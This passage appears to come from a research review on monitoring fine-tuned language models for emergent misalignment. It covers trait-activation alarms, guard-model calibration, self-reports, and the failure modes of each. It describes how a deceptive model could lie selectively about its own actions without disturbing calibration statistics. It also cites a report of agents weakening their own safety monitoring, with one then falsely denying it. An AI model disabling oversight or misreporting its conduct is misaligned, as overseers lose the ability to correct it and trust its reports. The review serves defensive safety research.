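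### Does truthfulness fall first?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide evidence on timing, although they measured accuracy on TruthfulQA rather than calibration. They trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared each checkpoint with a copy trained on secure code. This comparison separates the effect of insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning might do.

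Conduct got significantly worse in 7 runs and truthfulness in 13, but only 5 runs had both declines. For those 5, the table gives the approximate last step, out of 40, before each decline.

| Model | Before conduct declined | Before truthfulness declined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 36 |
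| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 32 |

Among the seven misaligned runs, conduct declined first in three and truthfulness declined first in one. An alarm triggered by a decline in truthfulness would therefore have come before the misconduct in one of the seven. It would also have gone off in eight runs where conduct never got significantly worse.

Progress on the training task was a more useful cue. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training early enough to avoid misalignment and still kept at least 90% of the skill.

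That margin disappeared when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, which is closer in content to the questions about harm. All 12 models became misaligned, after 38.6% of progress on average. Truthfulness declined in only seven of them, and it did so late, as it had with insecure code. For this kind of training, a loss of truthfulness would usually come too late to serve as a warning, if it came at all.

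### An alarm that reads activations

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built an alarm that tracks conduct more directly. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they ran the original model with instructions to show it and with instructions to show its opposite. If $\bar{h}^+$ and $\bar{h}^-$ are the average activations in the two conditions, the trait's direction is

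$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-}{\lVert \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^- \rVert}.$$

Every ten training steps, the model was given 115 neutral prompts to measure how far its average activation had moved along each of seven directions. A regression model used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the alarm went off if the prediction exceeded 6%. The regression model was fitted on four training datasets and tested on three others, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that their measured rate of misaligned answers was above 6%.

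| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The calibration alarm detects dangerous behavior very well but gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the change in behavior four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and afterwards four times. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to test fully.

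Even the exact order is uncertain for many runs. The researchers measured conduct with one answer to each of 72 questions. If all the answers were usable, a checkpoint counted as dangerous when at least five were misaligned, so a single answer could move the apparent start of the misconduct by a checkpoint.

One of the seven directions is labelled "confidence", but it has little to do with calibration. It reflects the difference between instructions to be confident and instructions not to be, and the researchers measured it before the model began to answer. When they removed traits one at a time, they removed confidence first. An alarm that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions on the test checkpoints as an alarm that used all seven traits.

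All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous. To see whether the alarm also reacts to harmless training, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either reckless or careful answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. Training on the careful answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones did, yet the alarm flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints across the four models.

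Longer harmless training caused more false alarms. Over 626 steps on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on movement along the main axis of change flagged about 69% of checkpoints, though no model became dangerous. Accounting for the number of training steps cut false alarms to zero for three models and 2.8% for the fourth. But an alarm that combined the step count with all seven directions still flagged 95% of Llama's checkpoints. ECE can also rise during healthy training, so a calibration alarm would need a similar control for training length.

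The alarm didn't transfer reliably between models either. Without refitting, it caught every dangerous checkpoint of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 but missed every one of a Qwen model of the same size. Refitting on the Qwen model's own training runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%. The alarm never went off when a model was already misaligned at the start, because it measures change from the starting point.

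Other warning signs may appear even earlier. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the size of the training gradient peaked well before behavior changed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

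*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) predicts failures before training begins. An AI system reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad conduct. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often each kind of failure occurs and how prone the target model already is to it. On new datasets and stronger models than it was fitted on, the forecast had an AUROC of 0.80. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting a 22% chance of failure, the observed rate. The gain is modest, but the warning comes early enough for developers to change the data.

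Researchers could reuse much of this work to test calibration directly. They could run a labelled probe set on each of Nghiem and colleagues' checkpoints, compute ECE for the dangerous and careful versions of the same training, and check whether the two ECE values diverge before the misconduct starts.

### Classifiers that screen for harmful content

Calibration can apply to harm if a separate model estimates the probability that a prompt or reply is harmful. Many developers use such a classifier, called a *guard model*.

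*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that guard models tend to be overconfident. Their calibration was notably poor on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules), and the guard models were not robust to replies from different kinds of model. Temperature scaling helped. Guard models are therefore least trustworthy on inputs designed to fool them, which may also be the ones an operator most wants to catch.

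Miscalibration in a guard model usually indicates a problem with the guard and not with the model it screens. It could still indirectly reveal a change in the screened model's behavior. If harmful replies became more common, the guard's estimates would become too low, as the estimates for unsafe posts did in Roitman's example. But the operator would need labelled replies to discover this, and could use those labels to count the harmful replies directly.

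Guard models also miss harm that isn't visible in the text. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran Meta's Llama Guard on their training data, it flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, even though training on some of those datasets made the model misbehave broadly. Llama Guard and a second AI judge flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Recalibrating a guard model wouldn't help it catch the false-fact examples, because an example that merely misstates a recent event contains nothing harmful to detect.

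### When the model controls the report

An operator could also ask a model about its conduct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 models trained on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on traits such as harmful or harmless. On a scale from 0 to 1, average self-rated misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first training and fell to 0.19 after the retraining. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

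These self-ratings are more relevant to conduct than a model's confidence in an answer, but they can be too favorable. After retraining, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.14 on average, while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43, about six times that of the original models. An operator who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked. The study also compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether self-ratings change before conduct does.

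Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport its state. Such a model might also misreport its confidence, since stated confidence is part of its output. If a model gains something by appearing reliable, it can state 95% confidence regardless of its internal probabilities. It can also answer a set of probe questions honestly and misreport only when asked about its own conduct.

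Such selective lying would barely change calibration statistics. Suppose a model makes 10,000 statements and is perfectly calibrated, except that 20 statements about its own actions are lies told at 99% confidence. The lies add about 0.002 to its ECE. With ten bins and 80% accuracy, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.01.

An agent's own account of its behavior may not be enough to reveal misbehavior. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

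The denial could have been an error, if the agent had lost track of what it had done, or a lie. The agent could have sounded equally sure either way, so its stated confidence would not have shown which it was. Checking the denial requires a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.
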